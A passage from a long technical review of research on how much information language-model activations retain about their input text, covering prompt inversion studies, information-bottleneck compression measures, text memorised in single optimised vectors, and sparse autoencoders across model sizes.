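| BERT large, mathematical web pages | 72.3% (0.891) | 26.8% (0.641) | 12.6% (0.528) | 9.6% (0.491) |

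At 512 tokens, then, the largest model scores only 0.3 percentage points above Badger's small next-token transformer.

The vector may hold as much about longer texts as about shorter ones, even though accuracy falls steeply with length. If guessing common tokens gets 4.67% right here too, Qwen recovers about five tokens per passage beyond guessing at every length from 16 to 512. For the Llama model the figure is three to five, and for BERT on web text four to seven. These numbers are rough, because the models have different vocabularies and an error of half a percentage point in the guessing rate shifts the 512-token figures by two or three tokens. Still, they seem more consistent with a small, fixed number of readable tokens than with a number that shrinks as the text grows. That would fit Badger's argument well, particularly if the readable tokens are the most recent ones, but he reports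 only averages over all positions.

Part of the fall may also come from how he trained the decoders. He kept the total number of training tokens the same for all lengths, so the decoder for 16-token passages saw 32 times as many passages, each with its own vector, as the decoder for 512-token passages.

Accuracy is higher on mathematical pages at every length, though Badger tried these pages only with BERT. Mathematical text is more predictable, so some of the gain probably comes from the decoder filling in standard phrasing. Its tokens can also be shorter. With the tokenizer of Badger's small models, a token covers an average of 2.82 bytes of mathematical text, compared with 3.92 bytes of general web text.

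### Short prompts that decoders can recover

An older result seems to contradict Badger's. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to recover prompts of up to 64 tokens from Llama-2 7B's next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Its token F1 score, which measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, was 78 out of 100.

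A model's next-token probabilities carry nearly the same information as its last-layer state. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple transformation of the probabilities yields a linear function of that state. In the usual case, where the function loses no information, anyone with enough of the probabilities can reconstruct the state up to a linear change of coordinates. The paper's decoder, trained on states reconstructed this way from Llama 2, recovered 27.0% of the prompts exactly, almost the same as before.

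Badger attributes the difference from his own results to short prompts and a less diverse collection of texts. His table supports both explanations, as do Morris and colleagues' results on prompts from outside their main collection. Exact recovery dropped to 10.5% for code-writing instructions and to 6.3%, with an F1 score of 56, for conversational prompts about helpfulness and harm.

The decoders also differ. Morris and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model that writes the prompt one token at a time, so it can use the words it has already written and fill gaps with plausible English. In Badger's memory models, next-token prediction alone gets over 40% of tokens right when the preceding ones are correct. Badger's own decoder produces all the tokens in one pass, so fluent guessing inflates its accuracy less. But it has to choose each word separately, so if a vector leaves open whether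 the text mentions New York or Los Angeles, it may produce "New Angeles".

The errors that Morris and colleagues describe also show how much the measured recovery depends on the choice of score. Their decoder turned a question about John Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* into a nearly identical one about J.D. Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a test with personal details, it recovered country names in 76% to 87% of cases but surnames in fewer than 2%. A last-token state can evidently convey the form and subject of a short prompt even when the decoder gets the names wrong, but token accuracy gives little credit for this.

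Morris and colleagues also found evidence that traces of the input can survive even when they are almost useless for prediction. They replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia paragraph with a synonym and compared Llama-2 7B's next-token probabilities before and after. Further into the text, the two distributions became practically the same for prediction, but their 16-bit values still differed, mostly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which hold 98% of the probability on average, and recovery of the input fell by 45% on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Badger's argument explains why training might not preserve the text, but it doesn't show that training removes it.

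When Nazir and colleagues gave a decoder the states from several steps of Llama 2's output instead of one, exact recovery of prompts rose from 27.0% to 51.2%. The later states come from positions after the prompt, where the model has attended to the prompt again. If the first state already identifies the prompt, as the injectivity theorem would suggest, the later ones add no information about it in the strict sense. The improvement is then hard to explain unless much of the information in the first state was inaccessible to the decoder.

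### How far the evidence on scale reaches

Badger's claim that scale makes little difference rests on a narrow range of models. The largest has about 1 billion parameters, roughly 400 times fewer than the largest Llama 3.1 model. The three finished models come from different developers and have different vocabularies and training data. BERT also learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. At 512 tokens, BERT ranks first and Llama last by accuracy, but the entropy ratio reverses the order.

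The comparison with Badger's small models has a further problem. In most of the small-model tests, he replaced the frozen token embeddings with trainable ones because this made the controls work better. The small models could therefore adapt their inputs somewhat to the reconstruction task. He kept the embeddings frozen in the finished models, which may have put the larger models at a disadvantage and hidden a real improvement with size. He also tested only the last layer, and the results could differ in middle layers.

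The best evidence for his claim about size comes from Morris and colleagues, who compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the same vocabulary and similar training. They used a decoder with 60 million parameters to recover prompts of up to 16 tokens. The F1 score was 60.1 for the GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, 59.8 at 355 million, 60.2 at 774 million and 60.0 at 1.56 billion, so a 13-fold increase in size made no visible difference. Enlarging the decoder raised the score for the smallest GPT-2 model to 65.4 with 220 million decoder parameters and 67.5 with 738 million.

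Those numbers could mean that the four models hold about the same amount of readable information, or that the small decoder reached its own limit on all of them and missed extra information in the larger ones. Running the largest decoder on all four sizes would help show which is true, but Morris and colleagues varied the decoder only on the smallest model. They also applied a decoder trained on Llama-2 7B to the larger versions, and the F1 score fell from 77.7 to 54.9 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 53.0 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This drop is weak evidence about how much the larger models retain, because the decoder was not trained on their outputs.

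As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated Badger's single-vector test on a larger model. Some later work assumes the opposite of Badger's view. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored hidden states a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input" and cites SIPIT as a method that reconstructs the prompt from the last-token state. That overstates what SIPIT does, because SIPIT needs the activations at every position. Nobody has yet shown efficient recovery of a long, varied passage from the last-token state of an ordinary language model.

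## The view that larger models discard more detail about single tokens

Researchers who try to recover a text from its activations usually count all tokens equally, although only some details of a text help a model predict what follows. Conklin and colleagues base their account on this difference, describing training as lossy compression, similar to making an MP3 file, which leaves out frequencies that people can't hear. They argue that a language model learns to drop the details of its input that don't help it predict the following text, and that larger models drop more of them than small ones.

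Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that dropping details might improve a model because inputs that play similar roles then end up close together, so the model can treat an unfamiliar input much like the familiar ones near it. He also argues that a model has to discard information because trillions of words don't fit into its weights. That is true of the weights, but a single activation vector has room for hundreds of tokens, so lack of space probably isn't why activations lose detail.

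### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 2000 as a precise account of which details to keep. Let X be the input, Z the activation and Y the text that the model has to predict. The best encoding minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta I(Y;Z),$$

where β sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping for one bit about the output.

Suppose the input is one of four equally likely words, "Monday", "Tuesday", "red" and "blue", and that "morning" always follows the days and "paint" always follows the colours. An activation that identifies the word carries 2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the output, so the expression equals 2 − β. An activation that records only whether the word is a day or a colour carries 1 bit about each, so the expression equals 1 − β. Recording the category is better than recording the word, whatever β is. If β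 is below 1, recording nothing is better still, because the expression is then 0.

Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and they measure how well a model compresses by the ratio of expressivity to complexity. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for the activation that identifies the word and 1 for the activation that records the category. If all the information the activation carries about the output comes from X, the ratio cannot exceed 1, by the data processing inequality. Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the bound on optimal compression, but they note that the best achievable ratio for a given source of text may be lower.

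In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that training would have a fitting phase, in which a network gains information about the output, and a compression phase, in which it loses unneeded information about the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small image classifiers, although later researchers disputed how general the compression phase is.

It isn't obvious that transformers would compress information in this way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that training doesn't necessarily reach an optimal bottleneck, and that residual connections, through which each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, tend to inhibit compression.

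### How soft entropy works

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, his doctoral thesis, developed the method that he and his colleagues later used to look for the two phases in language models. The method, soft entropy, starts by scaling each activation to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then compares the activation with 100 reference points chosen at random on the unit sphere. For an activation z and reference points w₁ to w₁₀₀, a softmax turns the cosine similarities into weights that add up to 1:

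$$p_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}.$$

Averaging these weights over all positions and texts gives a distribution that shows how a layer's activations spread over the sphere. The entropy of this distribution, divided by its maximum of log 100, is close to 0 if all the activations point the same way and 1 if they cover the reference points evenly. To find out how much of the spread depends on, say, the current token, Conklin and colleagues repeat the calculation for each token's activations separately and subtract the weighted average:

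$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,H(Z|X=x).$$

They then average the result over all layers. (Mutual information is symmetric, so subtracting the remaining uncertainty about Z, as here, is equivalent to subtracting the remaining uncertainty about X.)

In a simplified case, there are four reference points and two equally common words, "bank" and "river", and each activation puts all its weight on the nearest point. If the activations for "bank" divide evenly between points 1 and 2, and those for "river" between points 3 and 4, the layer as a whole covers all four points and has a normalised entropy of 1. Each word covers only two points and has an entropy of 0.5, so the token information is 0.5. In another model, activations might cluster by the topic of the passage, so that both words spread evenly over all four points. The entropy within each word is then 1 and the token information is 0. All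 activations can still be distinct in both models, so compression in this sense is compatible with the injectivity theorem.

The parameter ε, called the temperature, controls how strongly the softmax favours the nearest points. In a wide vector space, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and typical cosine similarities shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the width. At a fixed temperature, the activations of wide models would seem to cover the reference points evenly whatever the models had learned. Conklin and colleagues therefore lower the temperature as the width grows, to approximately

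$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\log 100}}.$$

In the thesis, Conklin tested the estimator on samples from normal distributions, whose true entropy he could calculate. The estimator was more accurate than sorting each component into bins, and slightly less accurate than grouping the vectors into clusters, which takes much more computation. The test vectors had 16 to 256 components, far fewer than the 5,120 in the largest model he and his colleagues later studied.

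With 100 reference points, the measure can register at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per layer. The highest token information that Conklin and colleagues report for any finished model is 0.15 on the normalised scale, or about 1 bit. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens would take 15.6 bits. A value this low means that the token's identity has only a moderate effect on the general direction of the activation, not that the model has lost the token's identity.

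### The label takes the place of the input

Long contexts rarely recur, so Conklin and colleagues replace the full input with a label. The label is either the current token alone or a bigram, trigram or quadgram (the current token with the one, two or three tokens before it). They still measure one activation at a time, and use the label only to group activations.

They label the output the same way, with one to four of the tokens that follow. Later positions can attend to an activation, so training adjusts it to improve predictions of later tokens as well as the next one.

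These substitutions weaken the connection with the bottleneck theory. The ratio of expressivity to complexity can't exceed 1 if X is the whole input, but it can if X is only the current token. Suppose the current token is always "the" and the earlier words determine what comes next. The activation then carries no information about the current token, because that token never varies, but it may carry plenty about the next one. A high ratio could therefore mean that a model uses the earlier context well, which is also a sign of a good model, rather than that it has compressed the current token well.

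Estimates for longer labels can be inflated, because a quadgram that occurs only once in the sample seems to explain its single activation completely. Conklin and colleagues consider the token, bigram and trigram values reliable but treat the quadgram values with caution, and they use trigrams to compare model sizes.

### Three sizes of OLMo2

The main experiment uses OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes copies saved at many points during training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, through these copies, using at most 512 tokens of context.

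The 7-billion-parameter model goes through both predicted phases. Its information about the output rises early in training, and its information about the input falls later, around when its next-token loss begins to level off. During this second phase, information about the output holds steady with single-token labels, as the theory predicts, but falls with trigram labels. The proposed explanation is that the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can't compress one without the other. Information about the input falls by a larger proportion, so the ratio between the two still improves, but the model also loses some information relevant to the output.

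The 32-billion-parameter model follows much the same course, and both models approach the bound. The 1-billion-parameter model completes the fitting phase, then oscillates and drifts slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model may need at least a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

They also divide each model's information among the labels. The information that an activation carries about a bigram is its information about the current token plus what the previous token adds once the current one is known. They do the same for the third and fourth tokens and express each part as a share of the total entropy H(Z). The current token has a larger share in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models, and the tokens before it have a smaller share.

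This result is plausible. To represent "bank" differently in a passage about rivers and a passage about loans, a model has to move the two activations apart, and each may end up closer to the activations of other words from the same kind of passage. The current token then explains less of an activation's direction, and the context explains more. This changes what the activations represent most distinctly, but at the 500th token of a text, a model that gives up some detail about that token for detail about the other 499 could easily carry more information about the text as a whole.

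The evidence for a difference between sizes is also weak, because it comes from three models in one family and the contrast depends on the 1-billion-parameter model alone. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other collections of text, but only for the 7-billion-parameter model. For all three sizes, they found the same general pattern of expansion and compression whether or not common labels counted for more than rare ones. These checks don't rule out that the smallest model drifted because of some peculiarity in how it was trained.

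### Other model families complicate the pattern

Conklin and colleagues also analysed two other families whose developers published copies saved during training. One of them, SmolLM2, gives some support to the idea of a size threshold. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model expands and compresses but, like the smallest OLMo2 model, doesn't approach the bound. Two smaller versions, with about 100 million and 400 million parameters, hardly compress, although the available copies start fairly late in training and may miss part of the process.

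In the Pythia family of models, the order is reversed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compresses late in training, as the theory predicts, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model is still expanding. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. Conklin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of training data. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. The larger Pythia model may therefore have stopped training before compression began, and the smaller one had less data to compress than the OLMo2 model did.

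Their explanation implies that the amount of data relative to model size matters more than size alone, and a rough calculation fits this.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | about 43 | still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | about 210 | compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | about 4,000 | drifts away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | compresses but doesn't approach the bound |

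Four models from three families are too few to establish such a relationship, especially since the families also differ in their data and training methods. They do show that a billion-parameter model can compress in some circumstances and that a model several times its size can fail to. In his thesis, Conklin found late compression in an even smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, averaged over five training runs. That result isn't directly comparable because he measured the overall entropy of the activations, not their information about trigrams.

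### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression improves a model, better models should hold less information about single tokens. Conklin and colleagues tested this on 47 finished models from six families. They judged each model by its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models.

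Models with less information about the current token tended to perform better on benchmarks (correlation −0.38), while information about the next token had almost no relationship with performance (0.08). Models with a higher ratio of output to input information tended to perform better (0.52), as did those in which a larger share of the information was about the preceding tokens.

These correlations are moderate, and models from the same family share much of their data and design, so the 47 models provide less independent evidence than 47 unrelated models would. The ratio also failed to predict scores on IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions (r = 0.07). Conklin and colleagues also grouped activations by whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response. The information about that label correlated much more strongly with the average score (0.76) than the ratio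 did, so what a model represents may matter more than how well it compresses.

The benchmark results are also only indirect evidence about size. Larger models usually score higher, so if they also hold less token information, scores will correlate with compression even if compression does nothing for performance. To allow for this, Conklin and colleagues calculated partial correlations that control for parameter count, though their discussion relies on the uncorrected values. Partial correlations can show whether compression predicts performance among models of similar size, but they can't show whether larger models compress more, because they remove the effect of size. Testing that would require comparing token information with parameter count directly, preferably within each model family. Conklin and colleagues' plots of 75 finished models suggest that any effect of size is fairly small,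 since the models cluster around similar values despite large differences in size and training.

### Less in each part, possibly more in total

The thesis contains two earlier comparisons of model size. In one, Conklin trained small transformers of three sizes on tasks such as turning questions into database queries, with ten random initialisations for each size. He binned the values of each vector component, calculated each component's entropy, and averaged the results. The larger models had lower entropy per component and did better on the tasks. Their activations also depended less on the identity of the token and separated different bigrams more clearly.

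Conklin uses a comparison with Morse code to explain why models with more room would use less of it. A letter takes one symbol if there are 26 symbols to choose from, but five if there are only two. The binary message is longer, but each symbol is easier to recognise over a noisy line because the receiver only has to tell two possibilities apart. Similarly, a wide model can spread information over many components and use fewer distinct values in each. This would help late in training, when the weight updates behave increasingly like random noise and the activations have to remain usable despite it. The explanation is an interpretation of the results, and he did not test it, for example by comparing how models of different widths respond to added noise.

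If the explanation is right, lower entropy per component doesn't imply that a larger model carries less information overall. A vector with 512 components at 3 bits each can hold three times as much as one with 128 components at 4 bits each. The actual totals could be lower because the information in different components may overlap, and the per-component average doesn't measure this overlap.

The same issue arises in the other comparison, which measured soft entropy in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Entropy over whole activation vectors rose steadily with model size. Conklin then measured entropy separately in blocks of 32 components. The largest models had lower entropy per block than the mid-sized ones, and the 12-billion-parameter model had nearly the same entropy per block as the smallest. But the smallest model's vectors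 have 128 components, which make four blocks, while the largest model's have 5,120, which make 160. With nearly equal entropy per block, the larger vector could hold up to 40 times as much entropy in total.

The rise in whole-vector entropy isn't good evidence that larger models encode more information. In the thesis, Conklin multiplied cosine similarities by 100 before the softmax at every width. For unrelated directions, the results typically vary by about 9 in a space of 128 dimensions but by only about 1.4 in a space of 5,120. The softmax is therefore much flatter for the widest model, which raises the measured entropy even if the activations are no more varied. The later temperature adjustment was meant to solve this problem. The block measurements avoid it because all blocks have the same width.

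By the block measure, larger Pythia models also devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to its context, in line with the OLMo2 result. (One figure caption says that the token share grows too, but this looks like a slip, since the figure's title and the main text both point the other way.)

Pythia models differ in depth as well as width, so Conklin used a set of BERT models to separate the two effects. He compared models with 2 to 12 layers at a fixed width of 768, and models with widths of 128 to 768 at a fixed depth of 12 layers. Greater width and greater depth both shifted information from single tokens to their context, but width had the stronger effect. Depth did more to increase the share of information that none of the labels could explain. That share may be abstract information about grammar or meaning, or it may not be about the text in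 any useful sense. BERT uses context on both sides of a token, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text. Still, it is the clearest evidence that size itself causes the shift, because the OLMo2 and Pythia comparisons can't separate width from depth.

### Clustering by task

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with a different measure. It studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained worked examples of a rule, such as "a → b, b → c" for giving the next letter, followed by a new letter for the model to apply the rule to. Other rules included giving the previous letter or the capital. The researchers normally used 15 examples per prompt and 100 prompts per task, and recorded the last token's state at each layer.

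For two tasks s and t, let v_s and v_t be the average squared distances of the states from their task's mean, and let m_s and m_t be the two means. The measure for the pair is

$$\frac{v_s + v_t}{2\|m_s - m_t\|^2}.$$

The measure is low for a pair of tasks when each task's states are close together and far from the other task's states. Jiang and colleagues add up the measure over all pairs. In trained models, the total typically falls through the early layers, as the model infers the rule, and rises again in the later ones, as it computes its answer. An untrained model doesn't show this pattern.

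They compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Larger models tended to have lower values in the middle layers and did better on the tasks. All these models are far below the 7 billion parameters at which Conklin and colleagues saw clear compression in OLMo2, so whatever this measure captures changes with model size well below that size.

In the letter tasks, prompts for the same rule differ only in their examples. A low value therefore means that the choice of examples affects the last-token state much less than the rule does, which fits the view that larger models represent incidental detail less distinctly. But the measure is a ratio of distances, so it can fall without any loss of information about the examples. If two tasks each have an average squared distance of 1 and their means are 2 apart, the value is 0.25. Moving the means 4 apart reduces it to 0.0625, but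 the differences between prompts within each task stay the same, and a decoder could read the examples just as well. The smallest models may also score badly because they fail to work out the rule and so can't group their states by it. The tighter clusters in larger models could then come from recognising the task better, without any loss of detail about the examples.

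## The view that larger models carry more

Even if a larger model represents single tokens less distinctly, its activations could carry more information about the text as a whole. Conklin's finding that larger models give a larger share of their activations to context fits this possibility. But hardly anyone seems to defend it outright for the activations that a model forms as it reads. The best case for it draws on several researchers, most of whom were studying something else. (One related result concerns only the text that models produce: He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found that larger models write summaries that carry more information about the source.)

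### Room in a wider vector

The simplest argument is that larger models have wider vectors. A vector with d components of b bits each has at most 2 to the power d × b possible values, so it can carry at most d × b bits. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, which at 16 bits per component gives 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes up to 16.97 bits, and

$$\frac{65{,}536}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}862.$$

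The vector therefore has enough possible values to give every string of 3,862 tokens its own. There are more strings of 3,863 tokens than possible values, so some must share a value. A width of 8,192 doubles the storage to 131,072 bits and the limit to about 7,724 tokens.

Ordinary prose takes up less room than this. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 3 bits per token to encode the novels that Kuratov and colleagues used, so 65,536 bits would be enough for roughly 20,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128,000 tokens. A single last-token state can't hold all of a text that long, but the 405-billion-parameter version has room for four times as much because its vectors are four times as wide.

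This limit rarely matters for the activations at all positions combined, because each additional token adds 65,536 bits of storage at every layer and at most 17 bits of new text. The limit in *L²M* applies to this combined storage. A model's predictions for the second half of a text depend on the first half only through its stored state and the current token, so the mutual information it captures between the halves is at most a constant times the size of that state, plus the information in one token. A transformer's state grows with the text because it stores vectors for every earlier position. Mamba, an architecture whose state has a fixed size, needs a larger model for longer texts. In tests on artificial sequences of up to 4,096 positions, GPT-2 models performed about equally well at all lengths, while small Mamba models did worse as the sequences grew.

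Having more room to store information doesn't show that a model uses it. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* estimated the entropy of activations in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. At each layer, the estimate rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. Lack of storage can't explain the plateau, because even 1,024 random tokens need only about 17,400 bits, a little over half of what one of the model's activation vectors can store. The plateau could come from the model or from the estimation method, and a test of one model can't show whether larger models level off at a higher value.

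### The floor set by next-token prediction

A second argument starts from the fact that larger models predict text better, which requires some information about the context. Let X be the context, Z the last-token state at the final layer, and Y the next token. The model computes Z from X alone, so by the data processing inequality,

$$I(X;Z) \geq I(Y;Z).$$

The model then predicts Y from Z with an average cross-entropy loss of L, which is an upper bound on H(Y|Z). Since I(Y;Z) equals H(Y) minus H(Y|Z), it follows that

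$$I(X;Z) \geq I(Y;Z) \geq H(Y) - L.$$

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the next token without any context, which depends on the vocabulary and the source of the texts but not on the model's size. Suppose it is 7 nats. A model with a loss of 3 nats must then carry at least 4 nats (5.8 bits) of information about the context, and a model with a loss of 2 nats must carry at least 5 nats (7.2 bits).

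The argument is sound and applies to ordinary activations, but the amounts are tiny. The lower loss raises the floor by 1.44 bits, while a 1,000-token passage from a novel contains about 3,000 bits. The floor can never exceed H(Y), which is at most 17 bits for Llama's vocabulary. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give a formula for how loss falls with size in the GPT-3 family. For a model with N parameters, the loss in nats per token is

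$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{1.47\times 10^{14}}\right)^{-0.070}.$$

This gives 2.30 nats at 1 billion parameters and 1.67 at 100 billion, so a hundredfold increase in size raises the floor by about 0.9 bits. Newer models follow different curves, but the 17-bit limit still applies to any model with Llama's vocabulary.

A higher floor doesn't mean that the state holds more information. Two models could each carry 2,000 bits about the context, and the larger one could have a lower loss only because its last step uses them better. The usable information about the next token probably does increase with model size. A model turns its final state into predictions with a matrix multiplication and a softmax, and training makes this step about as good as any decoder of that form can be. If a larger model has a lower loss, such a decoder can therefore extract more from its state about the next token, though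 this difference concerns only that one token.

Henighan and colleagues found a similar trend in models trained on images with captions. They estimated mutual information by comparing the probability a model gave to an image-caption pair with the probabilities it gave to the image and caption separately. The estimate grew smoothly with model size. The true relationship between images and captions was the same for every model, so the larger models had learned to use more of it. But the estimate is based on the models' predictions, so it doesn't show how much information about an image any particular activation retains.

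### Texts reproduced from a single vector

Kuratov and colleagues optimised an input vector until a frozen model reproduced a text, which directly tests whether larger models can use their extra capacity.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, added a new item to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only its embedding until the model reproduced a given text exactly from it, or for at most 3,000 steps. They used 20 short and 20 longer extracts from a blog post, and 20 passages from Spanish web pages. The table shows how many passages of each kind the models reproduced exactly.

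| Model | Width | Blog, about 23 tokens | Blog, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The clear trend with size partly reflects how well the search worked. On the longer blog extracts, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted only 60% of tokens correctly, even when given the correct preceding tokens. By the same measure, Kuratov and colleagues got at least 99% from this model on 512-token texts, so its vector could evidently hold more than Sastre and Rosá's search stored in it. Sastre and Rosá also used a higher learning rate for the largest model. Its searches on the longer extracts took about 700 steps on average, while nearly all those for the smallest Llama model reached the step limit.

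Kuratov and colleagues counted how many bits of the model's uncertainty the vector removed, which allows a better comparison. The last two columns of the table show this count divided by the width.

| Model | Width | Longest extract from a novel (tokens) | Bits removed, novels | Bits removed, random words | Bits per component, novels | Bits per component, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
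| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 501 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 96 | 431 | 630 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 1,108 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 3,292 | 3,383 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

For random words, the Llama models' capacity grows almost exactly in proportion to width. The parameter count grows more than sixfold over the same range but has no visible effect of its own. For novels, the largest model stores slightly more per component than the smallest, but the results vary by more than 10% between texts.

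Kuratov and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters matters in its own right. They write that the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models have the same theoretical capacity and that the larger one uses more of it. But the larger model has a third more components, so its theoretical capacity is higher, and this extra width explains most of the difference between the two.

In the Pythia family, bits per component fall as the models grow. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached only 128 tokens, fewer than the version half its size. Five models with about 1 billion parameters ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, so design and training can matter as much as a large difference in size.

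Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found the same contrast between the two families on a harder task. They made each model produce the whole text in one pass from two learned vectors, so it couldn't use earlier words to produce later ones. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters reproduced up to 362, 512 and 724 tokens of novels. Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters reproduced up to 128, 167 and 128.

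### How much the capacity depends on the reader

Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so a score of 99% can hide a failure to reproduce the text when the model has only its own output to go on. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 1,568-token texts with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.96% with the correct preceding tokens and 40% when the model wrote freely. The errors tended to start at the first or second token, and the rest of the text then went wrong too.

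Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, adding the next token only once the vector reproduced everything so far. By this stricter standard, Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so the large capacities are real, at least for this model.

They also cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly, and repeated the test. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector had the same width each time, so the gain came from the model's ability to decode it. Larger models may therefore have a second advantage, since they usually have more layers as well as wider vectors.

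Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity rises steadily with both depth and width, but some of their results don't fit. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. It also reproduced more tokens than the larger SmolLM3-3B at all four depths they tested on both. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced almost twice as many tokens as Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size.

The search method again makes a large difference. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the search to a smaller set of directions, the number of tokens they could fit in a vector rose from 335 to 957 for the full SmolLM2 model and from 214 to 697 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. These figures are lower bounds on what a vector can hold, so a model may rank low because the search works poorly on it.

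### From optimised vectors to ordinary activations

Even a perfect search would measure only capacity, because an optimiser finds these input vectors over hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas a model forms its activations in a single pass over the text. That pass may store far less of the text in the last-token state, from which Badger's decoders recovered little.

The optimised vectors don't work like summaries either. Tarasov and colleagues placed the vector for a passage in front of the passage itself and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the model could still read the full passage. On a test that required the model to write its answers, the vectors reduced accuracy almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering", meaning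 that the vector makes the model produce the right sequence of words without giving it a description of the text that it can use for anything else.

Searches with different learning rates also produced nearly perpendicular vectors for the same text. If many vectors represent one text, there is room for fewer texts overall. This may partly explain why the Llama vectors hold about 1 bit per component when the storage limit is 16.

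The vectors that trained compressors produce are closer to ordinary activations, because a network computes them by reading the text. *When Less is More* (2026) compared compressors built from Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, each trained to shorten texts by a factor of 4, 16 or 64. The larger ones learned faster and reached a lower loss, but they preserved the source less faithfully. They were more likely to replace facts in the text with knowledge from their training, and to rephrase passages loosely. For example, if an article gave an unusual date for a famous battle, the reconstruction might contain the usual one. Loss can still fall despite such errors, because a text contains far more predictable words than surprising facts.

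This counts against a simple rule that larger models retain more of their input. It isn't decisive, because the compressors had special training and the substitution might happen during either reading or reconstruction of the text.

### Sparse autoencoders on larger models

A different kind of evidence comes from attempts to break activations down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to look for features that people can interpret. In the version used by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the activation x becomes a list of coefficients z, and then an approximation x̂:

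$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b.$$

TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. The error is the squared distance between x and x̂, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An error of 0.3 means the approximation misses 30% of the variation.

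Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such autoencoders on models of increasing size, up to GPT-4. They used activations from five-sixths of the way through each network and allowed 32 active directions. For larger models, the autoencoders needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

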